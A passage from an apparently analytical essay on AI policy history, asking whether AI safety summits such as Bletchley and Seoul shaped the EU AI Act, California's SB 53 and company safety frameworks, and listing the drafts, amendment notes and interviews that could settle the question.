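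Summits may even have delayed some laws. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Governments that had just obtained voluntary pledges may have felt less need to legislate. This is difficult to test because we don't know what laws they would have passed, or when, without the summits.

### Records that would settle some of these questions

Dated drafts are the most useful records for tracing words. For the AI Act, any version dated between the Council of the EU's note of November 2023 and the January draft could show whether the Bletchley phrase was added together with the G7 list or separately. Ideally, it would also name the delegation or official who proposed the phrase. If the phrase first appeared in a draft from before 1 November, the case for direct borrowing would fail.

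Amendment notes are better evidence than matching words of why a text changed. California's committee analyses explain why capability thresholds entered SB 53, but not why the "protocol" became a "framework". A note from September 2025 that cited the Seoul commitments would be direct evidence that they prompted the change of term, a claim that currently has little support. For the EU code, researchers could compare the successive drafts with the comments that companies and campaign groups submitted between them. If an idea first appeared right after one organisation proposed it, that organisation would be the likely source.

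Researchers could also ask Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft when they began work on their frameworks. A company that started in the summer of 2024 with the Paris date on its project plan was probably responding to the Seoul commitments. If a company had a finished draft before May 2024, the deadline at most affected when it published. The officials who negotiated the commitments could say which clauses came from companies and whether any company resisted the pledge to hold back dangerous models.

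People forget, and those who worked on a summit have reason to remember it as important. Interviewers would get more reliable answers by asking which documents a drafter had open while writing than by asking whether the summit mattered. They should also speak to people who have nothing to gain from the answer, such as the lawyers who edited the text, and check the answers against emails and drafts from the time.
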